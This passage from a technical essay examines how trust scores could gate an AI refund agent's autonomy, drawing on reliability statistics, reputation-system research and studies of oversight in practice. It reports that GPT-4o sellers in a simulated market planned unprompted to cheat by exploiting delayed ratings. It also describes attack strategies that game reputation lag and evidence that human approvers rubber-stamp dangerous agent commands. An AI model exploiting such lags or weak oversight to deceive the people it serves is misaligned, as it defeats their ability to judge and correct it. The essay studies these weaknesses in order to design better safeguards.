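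Any gap between the promotion and demotion thresholds makes an agent's autonomy depend partly on its past scores. If the shop promotes at 0.90 and demotes below 0.80, an agent whose score has fallen from 0.92 to 0.85 keeps its autonomy, while one whose score has risen from 0.75 to 0.85 has to wait for promotion. The declining agent therefore has more autonomy than the improving one, even though their scores are the same. The shop could correct this by also looking at each agent's latest batch of work.

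A margin is probably still worth having, because constant switching is a nuisance. But anyone who audits the shop's agents should check their current scores as well as their levels. Shihab and colleagues also suggest gradually reducing the influence of an agent's old level when conditions stay steady, but they haven't tested this either.

### When one weakness blocks a permission

Averaging several inputs creates another problem, because a strong input can make up for a weak one. Under TRAP's formula, an agent with trust of 0.40 still reaches level 3 readiness if its stability is perfect and there is no risk.

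*Trust-Gated Capability Control* uses a rule under which one serious weakness can block a permission. Each agent has five scores, which measure how reliable its claims are, how cooperatively it behaves, how well it sticks to its role, how accountable it is to others, and how well it follows the institution's rules. Each is a beta score with a failure weight and a forgetting factor.

Some scores are prerequisites for others. An agent whose claims are unreliable can't be fully reliable in its role, for instance, so a low score for claims also lowers the score for the role:

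adjusted score = own score × (1 − c × (1 − prerequisite score))

Here c, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the score depends on the prerequisite. If c is 0.5, an agent with a role score of 0.75 and a claims score of 0.125 gets an adjusted role score of 0.42. If a score has several prerequisites, the system multiplies it by one such factor for each.

The system then combines the five adjusted scores into an average that is close to the lowest of them. It raises each score to the power −6, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power −1/6. Raising the scores to a negative power makes low scores count much more than high ones, so the lowest score largely determines the average.

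Suppose an agent scores 0.125 for claims, 0.82 for behavior and 0.75 for each of the others, all weighted equally. Its combined score is only 0.16, even without the adjustments for prerequisites, while an ordinary average would be 0.64. With a cut-off of 0.55, the agent would lose a permission that it would keep under an ordinary average. Each permission can also have a separate minimum for any score it depends on, and an agent that falls below one is refused that permission however good its combined score is.

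In the published simulation, one agent is about 90 percent reliable on all five measures for 80 steps. It then starts making false claims, and its claims pass only 30 percent of checks, but it remains cooperative. Over 400 repetitions, the system withdrew the agent's permission an average of 3.1 steps after this change, with a median of 2. A rule based only on cooperative behavior would not have withdrawn it.

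That speed may come from a cut-off set too close to an honest agent's normal score. With the simulation's failure weight of 3 and forgetting factor of 0.985, three steps of false claims would typically lower the claims score only from about 0.75 to 0.68. The combined score could therefore have fallen by only about a tenth, so it was probably around 0.6 before the attack.

An honest agent's claims score would fall just as far after two failed checks in a row. If it fails one check in ten, this happens about once every 110 steps, and it might then lose its permission too. The paper doesn't report how often honest agents lost permission this way. The system also recalculates permissions at every step with no margin around the cut-off, so an honest agent with a score near it could keep losing and regaining them.

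### How people give agents more autonomy in practice

Companies mostly limit their agents in simpler ways than by using a score. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68 percent of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, in which users often had to choose between tedious manual approvals and letting a language model decide.

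The AI company Anthropic has studied how much autonomy people give its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

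Users decided how much autonomy to give the agent by their own judgement, not by a score, though the pattern looks like gradual promotion. Claude Code required approvals by default, so part of the increase may come from people changing a setting they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions probably trust the agent more than those who gave up on it earlier. The study doesn't compare the harm done with and without approvals.

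Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) does make that comparison, and its results count against designs that treat human approval as the safe level. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid professionals, researchers replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

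Testers may have been less careful because the code wasn't theirs, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic mode was safe. But *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a similar result from an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority had explicit human approval.

Careless approval therefore undermines demotion as well as promotion, because requiring a person to approve a demoted agent's actions does little good if that person approves nearly everything.

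Claude Code demotes an agent if the automated check blocks three of its actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The user then has to approve its actions manually again. This rule might stop an agent that keeps trying the same dangerous command, but it relies on the kind of review that did poorly in the test.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. Even if the automated check caused the whole improvement, it judges each action separately, so the result would support checking actions rather than basing autonomy on a track record.

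No field trial shows that setting an agent's autonomy by a score reduces harm. Malik's network-repair system comes closest, but it has not been compared with fixed permissions. A proper trial would randomly assign similar agents to fixed or score-based levels, keep all other safeguards the same, and compare losses and staff time.

The shop could start by testing several promotion rules on last year's refunds, which its staff have already reviewed. For each rule, it could count how many wrong refunds the agent would have paid without review and how many hours of review the shop would have saved. It should also add a simulated slow decline in the agent's performance, because those records may not contain one.

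## Too little feedback and rare severe failures

Last year's refunds may also include too few expensive mistakes to show how often an agent makes them. If a mistake costs $1,000 and a review costs $2, the loss calculation limits the agent's failure rate to 0.2 percent. An agent that has handled 50 such refunds without a mistake might be within that limit, or it might fail once in every 30 refunds and have been lucky.

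### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less plausible it is that luck explains a clean record. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5 percent chance, so the highest plausible failure rate solves

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

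q ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, n clean runs put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The shop's agent therefore needs about 1,500 clean runs to support a ceiling of 0.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence means that an agent with a failure rate above the ceiling would pass this test less than one time in twenty. To estimate how likely it is that this particular agent meets the ceiling, the shop also needs a prior.

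If the agent fails once, the shop adds the probability of exactly one failure, n × q × (1 − q)^(n − 1), to the left side. If it fails more than once, the shop also adds the probability of exactly two failures, and so on up to the number observed.

| Failures seen | Runs needed to support a 0.2% ceiling | Failure rate in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 0% |
| 1 | 2,370 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 3,150 | 0.06% |
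| 3 | 3,880 | 0.08% |

The shop must fix the length of the test in advance. An agent that fails exactly 0.2 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of completing 1,500 runs without a failure, but if the count restarts after every failure, it has a 40 percent chance of passing within ten attempts. The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs, half the permitted rate, passes only 22 percent of the time.

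Success on small refunds is weak evidence about large ones, so a test of large refunds needs 1,500 runs on large refunds. If only ten of 1,000 daily requests are worth $1,000, those runs take five months instead of a day and a half, and reviewing them costs $3,000.

### How much of the evidence is the prior

The beta score first exceeds 0.998 after 499 clean runs, about a third of the 1,497 that the exact version of the rule of three requires. With a uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate is still above c after n clean runs is (1 − c)^(n + 1), so after 499 runs there is a 37 percent chance that the agent fails on more than 0.2 percent of runs. A shop that believes the prior and cares only about its average loss could still promote the agent then. To keep the chance of promoting an unfit agent to at most 5 percent, a shop needs 1,496 clean runs, one fewer than under the rule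 of three.

With a more favorable prior, the agent needs far fewer real successes. Suppose a vendor persuades the shop to start the agent with 1,000 imaginary successes because the vendor's other products did well. The agent then needs only 496 real ones to meet the same bound, so two-thirds of the evidence is assumed. With 1,500 imaginary successes, it would qualify before handling its first refund. The final score doesn't show how many successes were imaginary, so anyone who publishes a score should also publish the starting counts.

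Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a bound that needs no prior. Their software decides which of two contradictory entries to keep in a memory that several agents share, partly by how often each agent has been right on that subject. For high-stakes decisions, it uses the Wilson lower bound instead of the agent's raw success rate. If the true rate is p, the observed rate p̂ typically misses it by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wilson bound is the lowest p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of what the agent actually achieved:

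(p̂ + z²/2n − z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a clean record, this simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), so a newcomer with two successes in two tasks gets 0.34. The shop's agent, with 18 successes in 20, gets 0.70 from the full formula. These scores seem to fairly reflect how much the shop knows about each agent. Reaching 0.998 takes about 1,920 clean runs. The rule of three requires fewer, mainly because it allows a 5 percent chance of error on the low side, while 1.96 standard errors allow 2.5 percent.

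This design gives agents with no record a default score of 0.5. A gate based on the lower bound shouldn't use that default, because a first success would then lower the agent's score from 0.5 to 0.21. Jlassi and colleagues tested memory entries, not permissions. In a synthetic benchmark, using each agent's history raised the share of correct decisions from 63 to 69 percent.

### Failure rates too low to test

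If a mistake costs $1 million instead of $1,000, the highest acceptable failure rate drops to 0.0002 percent, and the test requires 1.5 million runs without a mistake. Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer with no prior knowledge who watches a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more, the observer would first have to watch a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. Such a target is reasonable for aircraft, because even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 has about a one-in-ten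 chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Strong prior belief can justify a claim of reliability far beyond the length of the test, but the claim then rests almost entirely on that belief. In general, the probability that a program will run for another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without failure, is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a, where a and b describe the observer's prior belief. With a = 1, the program has an even chance of lasting another b + t₀ hours. To claim an even chance of lasting another million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must start with b = 999,000, so the test contributes only 0.1% of the million hours.

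Fixing each failure as it appears helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones rarely cause any. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

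Running more copies of a system shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

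However, they also found an exception that matters for the shop. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same demonstration takes 16 days, because it depends on the number of inputs rather than the time the system spends in use. The shop can likewise replay old refund requests far faster than customers send new ones. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their paper and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test itself, including whether its marking of answers as right or wrong can be trusted. They also pointed out that, contrary to what others often claimed, they had never set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

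The same reasoning applies to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. For the shop, measuring a failure rate of 0.2 percent with the same precision would take 48,000 requests and 96 mistakes, which would cost $96,000 if nobody caught them.

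By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers on the same streets. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. This is strong evidence about the injury rate, a question Kalra and Paddock had expected a few million miles to settle. It doesn't settle the death rate, because the published figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

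### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers judge a car's safety from designs, simulations and inspections as well as miles driven, and ignoring that other evidence seems wasteful. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, defends the simple calculation from miles alone as a check on safety claims. A claim that fails this check even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

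The reworked version appears in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a goal ε and a probability θ that the system's failure rate is at or below ε, which is much less than a complete prior. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim under test.

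Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε. After a clean record, the worst prior has probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

and solving for a confidence of 95 percent gives

n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

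Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at one hundredth of that rate. The first and last figures for cars below are theirs. The others come from the same formula. For the shop, the ceiling is 0.2 percent and the goal is 0.002 percent.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles without a death | Clean refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 380 |
| 50% | 273 million | 1,490 |
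| 10% | 476 million | 2,590 |

An assessor who starts out 50 percent confident that a system meets its safety target needs almost as much evidence as one who uses the rule of three. Only strong prior confidence reduces the amount much, and Zhao and colleagues would base that confidence on things like a simple, separately verified safety system that can stop the car. The shop could verify a small program that blocks any refund larger than the original payment, but it is hard to see what would justify 90 percent confidence that a language model misreads the returns policy less than once in 50,000 requests.

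A single death can also more than cancel the discount. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and 90 percent prior confidence, the formula requires about 186 million miles without a death. After one death, Zhao and colleagues require 3.88 billion. With a uniform prior, one death raises the requirement only from about 730 million to 1.15 billion. The increase is larger with 90 percent prior confidence because, after a death, the worst case is that a car that meets the goal would be nearly perfect, which makes the death strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

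Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 extension, adds a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the one before it failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a system starts with little exposure and gets more as safe operation tightens the prediction for the next stretch. Gradual promotion should work much like this, with a stated risk at every step.

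### What to assume about a new agent

A new agent has no record, so designers have to pick a default score. A high default encourages identity resets and exposes the shop to the mistakes of bad newcomers. If the default is low, good newcomers get little work and so can't build a record. The beta score's default of 0.5 has the same effect as a zero if every permission requires at least 0.55.

Burnett, Norman and Sycara proposed a less arbitrary default in *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes* (2010). An agent learns which visible features of its past partners went with good work, and uses them to predict how a stranger will behave. The prediction, a, replaces the 1/2 in the beta score:

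score = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

If agents from one vendor have been right 95 percent of the time, the vendor's next agent starts at 0.95. After 18 successes and 2 failures, it scores 0.90, compared with 0.86 under the standard formula, so its own record soon outweighs the stereotype. But a stereotype can confirm itself, because if the shop never tries agents from an unfamiliar vendor, it never finds out that they are good. A cheat can also imitate the features that earn a high starting score.

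A vendor's success with similar software is weaker evidence about its next product than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini apply the beta formula to products instead of tasks. If a vendor's last five agents all met the standard, the formula gives a one-in-seven chance that the sixth won't. Even this estimate assumes the six are comparable, and there was no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

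Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version must drive, depending on how confident the assessor is that it is at least as safe as the old one. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed and the assessor is certain of the claim, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 percent confidence it needs another 19 million. At 80 percent it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had strong grounds to believe in the old design and has only a vague assurance about the new one. A vendor's promise that its new refund agent is "at least as good" as the old one is therefore worth very little unless the vendor can support it with evidence.

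The remaining option is to give the agent trial tasks. Reviewing 1,500 refunds costs $3,000. Replaying old refunds costs less but tests the agent only on last year's problems. A shop with several candidates could use the stereotype to choose which agent to try first, then use the trial results to decide what that agent may do.

### Silence is not success

All of these calculations assume that somebody notices and records every failure, but many dissatisfied buyers on eBay left no feedback. Nosko and Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), found that the average seller had 99.3 percent positive ratings and the median seller had 100 percent. When they divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, so that missing feedback counted against the seller, the average fell to about 64 percent and scores varied much more between sellers. Buyers were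 more likely to return to eBay if they had bought from sellers who scored well on this measure.

People who do leave ratings are often too kind. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labor market where the share of jobs that earned five stars rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. Employers' private ratings, which freelancers couldn't see, did not rise in the same way. Once the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, the private ratings became inflated too. Filippas and colleagues think raters didn't want to harm the person they were rating, and that an honest four stars did more harm as high ratings became normal.

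The rule of three gives a weaker bound when some failures go unreported. If customers report one failure in five, 1,500 requests without a complaint put the failure rate below 1 percent instead of 0.2 percent, and the shop needs 7,500 to support the lower ceiling. If nobody ever reports an undeserved refund, no number of requests without a complaint puts an upper limit on how many there could be.

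Kindness should matter less with software than with human sellers, since a refund agent has no livelihood to lose and can't leave a bad rating in return, though staff may still go easy on an agent that a colleague built. Ignorance matters just as much, because a customer who gets too much money has no more reason to speak up than when a person makes the mistake. Inattention may well be worse with software. Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its requests, probably more out of habit than kindness, so the shop shouldn't take a high approval rate for a high success rate.

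One big advantage of software is that the shop has a log of every refund, so it can check even the ones nobody complained about. A marketplace can't easily open every parcel.

### Random audits and near misses

The shop should choose those checks at random, so that customers' silence doesn't affect which refunds get checked. If 1,500 randomly chosen refunds all turn out to be right, the rule of three applies again. If the auditors catch only four mistakes in ten, the shop needs to check 3,750 refunds and find no mistakes to support the same conclusion. Planting known errors is a good way to find out how many the auditors catch.

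Random audits often miss very rare failures. If one refund in 10,000 goes badly wrong, 1,500 audits have a 14 percent chance of including at least one. The shop can do better by auditing a larger share of the expensive refunds, choosing at random within each price range and estimating a separate failure rate for each range.

Near misses are more common than losses, so they provide evidence sooner. A near miss might be a $9,000 refund that the agent tried to pay but a spending limit blocked. Suppose there is normally one loss for every ten near misses. Then 1,500 requests without a near miss put the rate of losses below 0.02 percent. If the shop counted only losses, it would need 15,000 requests without one to reach the same bound. But the shop has to know the ratio of losses to near misses, which changes whenever somebody adjusts the limits. For similar reasons, Zhao and colleagues object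 to basing safety claims about driverless cars on the trend in how often human drivers take over.

Near misses are much better grounds for taking autonomy away. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incidents, including one in which three cars entered the same closed construction zone. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The regulator was right not to wait for a crash, since similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and a fix that didn't prevent more of them.

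### Pooling records across copies

If 100 shops use the same agent and each has 15 clean refunds of $1,000, their pooled records contain the 1,500 that no shop could collect quickly alone. Pooling is probably the best remedy for a short record, and human sellers have nothing like it. It works if the copies of the agent run the same software and handle similar requests.

When shops send an agent different kinds of requests, its average failure rate can hide poor performance at one shop. Suppose 100 shops each send an agent the same number of requests. If the agent never fails at 99 of them but fails 10 percent of the time at the hundredth, which has an unusual returns policy, its pooled failure rate is 0.1 percent. The hundredth shop would greatly underestimate its risk if it relied on that figure, so a pooled record should also show the results for each shop.

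A harder problem is that copies fail together. The three Waymo cars' mistakes weren't independent, and the company's excellent record on ordinary streets did little to predict how the cars would behave at a freeway closure. Suppose the 100 shops each handle 1,000 requests a day for 90 days without a failure. By the rule of three, 9 million clean requests put the failure rate below one in 3 million. But some failures hit every copy on the same day, for example when a payment company changes the format of its receipts. For those failures, the record contains only 90 observations, one per day, which isn't enough to rule out a monthly failure that could affect all 100,000 of that day's requests.

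Adding another 900 shops wouldn't improve that figure. The remedies are to run the agent for longer, to test it on deliberately unusual days, and to update a few shops before the rest, so that a fault in a new version doesn't reach every copy at once.

A second check by a different vendor's agent helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 2 percent of refund requests are hard, and each of two agents gets half of the hard ones wrong and all the others right. Each agent then fails on 1 percent of requests. If their failures were independent, both would be wrong on one request in 10,000, but because they fail only on the hard requests, both are wrong on one in 200.

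## Late feedback and agents that change

Even a long record that includes every failure describes the agent's past behavior. Reports of its latest mistakes may not have arrived yet, and the agent may have changed since it earned its score.

### From the mistake to the score

Suppose the shop's agent handles 200 refunds a day, and a mistake takes 14 days to affect its score, a delay called the reputation lag. If the agent's failure rate rises from 1 to 10 percent today, it will complete 2,800 refunds before the rise begins to affect its score. About 280 of those refunds will be wrong instead of 28.

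The score can even rise in the meantime. An agent with 990 successes and 10 failures has a beta score of 0.989. If the shop counts each refund as a success until somebody complains, and the agent gets every refund wrong for 14 days, its score rises to 0.997 just before the first complaint arrives.

The lag can come from slow discovery, slow reporting or slow sharing. A customer who received too little might need ten days to notice, the staff might take three more to log the complaint, and other shops might hear about it a day later. Sharing reports instantly would save only that last day and cut the refunds from 2,800 to 2,600. The shop would gain much more by checking refunds itself instead of waiting for customers to notice.

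### What a cheat can gain from the delay

Kerr and Cohen were the first to describe reputation lag as something a cheat could exploit. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, studied the slow spread of reports in isolation, building on their 2019 formal model. In that model, pairs of users communicate at random times and share all their reports about an attacker. The attacker can treat a user well or badly, or wait. Users count the good and bad acts they have heard about, and refuse to deal with the attacker if the balance is too poor. A lag attack succeeds when a user accepts a deal they would have refused if they had known everything the attacker had done.

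Sirur and Muller proved that attackers do best by behaving well first, then waiting, then behaving badly until everyone refuses to deal with them. If a plan has a bad act just before a good one, swapping the two gives the good report more time to spread and the bad one less, so no user thinks worse of the attacker. Repeating the swap moves all the good acts to the start and all the bad ones to the end. The proof requires old reports to count as much as new ones.

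They also proved that once the good reports have reached everybody, it helps users to communicate more, because only bad reports are left to spread. Finally, they showed that it is NP-hard to work out whether an attacker can get away with a given number of bad acts, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. This difficulty gives users little protection, because an attacker doesn't need a perfect plan.

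The 2022 simulations measured how well the simple plan works among 400 users with about 3,900 links. Each linked pair exchanged reports once per unit of time on average, and a user refused to deal with the attacker after hearing of at least five more bad acts than good ones. An attacker that never behaved well could therefore commit five bad acts in total if there was no lag, but with enough lag it could commit five against each user, or 2,000. Attackers reached about half of this limit when they acted as often as all the users together exchanged reports.

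| Attacker's good acts | Most bad acts without lag | Most bad acts with lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 64 | 69 | 27,600 |

Attackers who scattered 64 good acts among their bad ones gained only about 64 more bad acts even at the highest speed, the same number as without any lag. Attackers who finished all 64 good acts first and then waited came close to 27,600 bad acts if they were fast enough. They had to wait only about one unit of time, since a report took 0.835 units on average to reach everyone. Choosing victims with few contacts helped slower attackers a little.

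The fastest attackers acted 2,500 times for each time the whole network exchanged reports. Sirur and Muller concede that this ratio may be unrealistic where news travels quickly, but consider it possible where reports take days or weeks. Software can act that fast, but a central database of scores would eliminate the slow spread they simulated, leaving only the delays in discovery and reporting.

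Language models sometimes plan to exploit such delays. Lei and colleagues delayed the ratings in their simulated market and asked the GPT-4o sellers about their plans. The sellers expressed an intent to exploit reputation lag 16.2 percent of the time, to cheat near the end of the market 100 percent of the time, and to exploit the opening rounds 43.4 percent of the time. The 16.2 percent probably understates the problem, because cheating in the opening rounds or near the end is also profitable when ratings arrive too late. These were stated plans from one model in five runs, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the sellers planned to cheat without being told to.

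### The same name, a different agent

Reputation lag also matters when nobody is cheating, because a vendor can change an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory without changing its name.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model itself:

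- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the agent to keep its answers short. One test later showed a 3 percent drop in quality, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

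The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and the instruction got past weeks of internal testing. A shop that reset its scores only when the model's name changed would not have reset them after any of the three changes.

Discovery was also slow the year before. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault that began on August 5, 2025 sent 0.8 percent of one model's requests to the wrong servers. The company began investigating only in late August. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31, and the company released a fix on September 4. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users fared much worse than others. Two shops could therefore have sent honest but contradictory reports about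 the same agent, and a system that averaged them would have treated a real fault as noise.

New models can change behavior more. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive releases from each of four families of open models, using five sets of 200 questions on truthfulness, fairness and safety. The score on each set changed by an average of 8 percentage points between releases, compared with about 2 in a rough simulation of chance. Almost half of the changes were for the worse. The truthfulness score fell from 51.3 percent for Qwen2 to 24.7 percent for Qwen2.5. These were small models answering test questions, so the 8-point average doesn't estimate how much a working refund agent would change. But it is good evidence that a newer release doesn't always keep its predecessor's strengths.

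A better average can also hide new mistakes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether search results are relevant. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 caused regressions, in which judgements that had been correct became wrong, at a rate of 4.8 percent with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would predict which cases an update breaks, and found no single sign that worked across tasks.

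Evidence of unannounced changes from one day to the next is weaker. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that the infrastructure changed silently, but language models often answer the same request differently, so one failure could easily be chance.

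### Which changes should reset a score

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that whenever the provider releases a new model version, the agent should be out of service until it passes a new validation, with no waivers for the riskiest agents. Murphy (2026) reports similar advice from the industry in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*.

If the shop started from nothing after every change and reviewed 1,500 refunds each time, each review would cost $3,000 and take seven and a half days of the agent's work. With monthly updates, the agent would be on probation a quarter of the time.

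A full reset also erases failures, so a vendor whose agent had a bad record could clear it by changing one line of the agent's instructions. When an agent changes, it seems better to suspend the autonomy it earned through past successes but keep its past failures on the record until new evidence outweighs them.

The shop can save most of the cost by running the old and new versions on the same past requests. *RADE* (2026) measures the share of requests on which two versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the versions differ on 45 of 1,500 old refunds, the staff need to examine only those 45, for $90. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or the two disagree, so

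new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

If the versions agree on all 1,500 requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.2 percent on the rate of disagreement. The comparison has to include refund amounts, because *RADE*'s measure would count refunds of $50 and $500 as the same outcome. The comparison is also weak evidence about how the versions would handle requests unlike last year's.

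Fan and colleagues would repeat the tests after any change to a model's weights, size, training, text encoding or chat format, but not when a developer republishes identical weights. They also want every score to state the exact version and the test date. The shop has to cover more than the model. The following rules are a reasonable start, though untested:

| Change | What to do with the old record |
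|---|---|
| Same model and settings, new label | Keep it |
| New or retrained model | Suspend autonomy until old requests and new work support it |
| New instructions, reasoning settings or memory handling | Rerun old requests before the change goes live |
| New tool | Keep it for old tasks, start a separate one for tasks that use the tool |
| Memory that grows every day, or changes nobody announced | Discount old evidence and watch for a decline |

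### How fast a score should forget

A forgetting factor works even if the shop doesn't know that anything has changed. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, examined when forgetting makes a score more accurate. An agent with five successes has a beta score of 0.86, or 0.75 with a forgetting factor of 0.5. After one failure, the ordinary score drops to 0.75 and the discounted one to just under 0.5. The discounted score is closer to the truth if the agent has just broken, but further from it if the agent was merely unlucky.

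ElSalamouny and colleagues modeled an agent that switches at random between four hidden states, in which it succeeds 100, 70, 30 or 0 percent of the time. Giving old and new results equal weight worked best when the agent never switched. It also worked best when the agent switched after most tasks, because the average over all four states was then the best guide to the next task. Giving old results less weight helped when the agent stayed in each state for a while, but the error then depended heavily on choosing the right forgetting factor, which sets how quickly old results lose weight.

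One rule of thumb sets the factor at 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of tasks over which behavior stays stable. If the shop's agent changes once a month, m is 6,000 and the factor is about 0.9998.

A forgetting factor caps the evidence behind a score, which limits how much a clean record can prove. With a factor of 0.99, the score rests on the equivalent of at most 100 tasks, so by the rule of three, even an agent that never fails can't show a failure rate below about 3 percent, however long it works.

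| Forgetting factor | Tasks remembered | Lowest failure rate a clean record can support | Tasks until old evidence loses half its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 26% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 6,931 |

Paying the shop's $1,000 refunds without review requires a failure rate below 0.2 percent. Neither of the first two factors could ever justify this, and 0.999 falls just short.

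Forgetting can also fail badly when combined with reputation lag. At 200 refunds a day, a memory of 100 tasks covers half a day, while mistakes take 14 days to surface. If the shop dates each failure to the original refund, the 2,800 tasks since then have reduced the failure's weight to less than a trillionth, and the score never falls. The shop should either count a failure from the day the report arrives or use a memory several times longer than the lag.

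Some systems discount by time instead of by task. In the design by Jlassi and colleagues, trust drifts back towards 0.5, halving the remaining distance every 30 days. An agent that builds a score of 0.9 and then waits 14 days for its good reports to spread has dropped to 0.79 by the time it starts to cheat. But a bad agent also benefits from waiting, because its score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in 60 days without it doing any work.

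### Holding back credit

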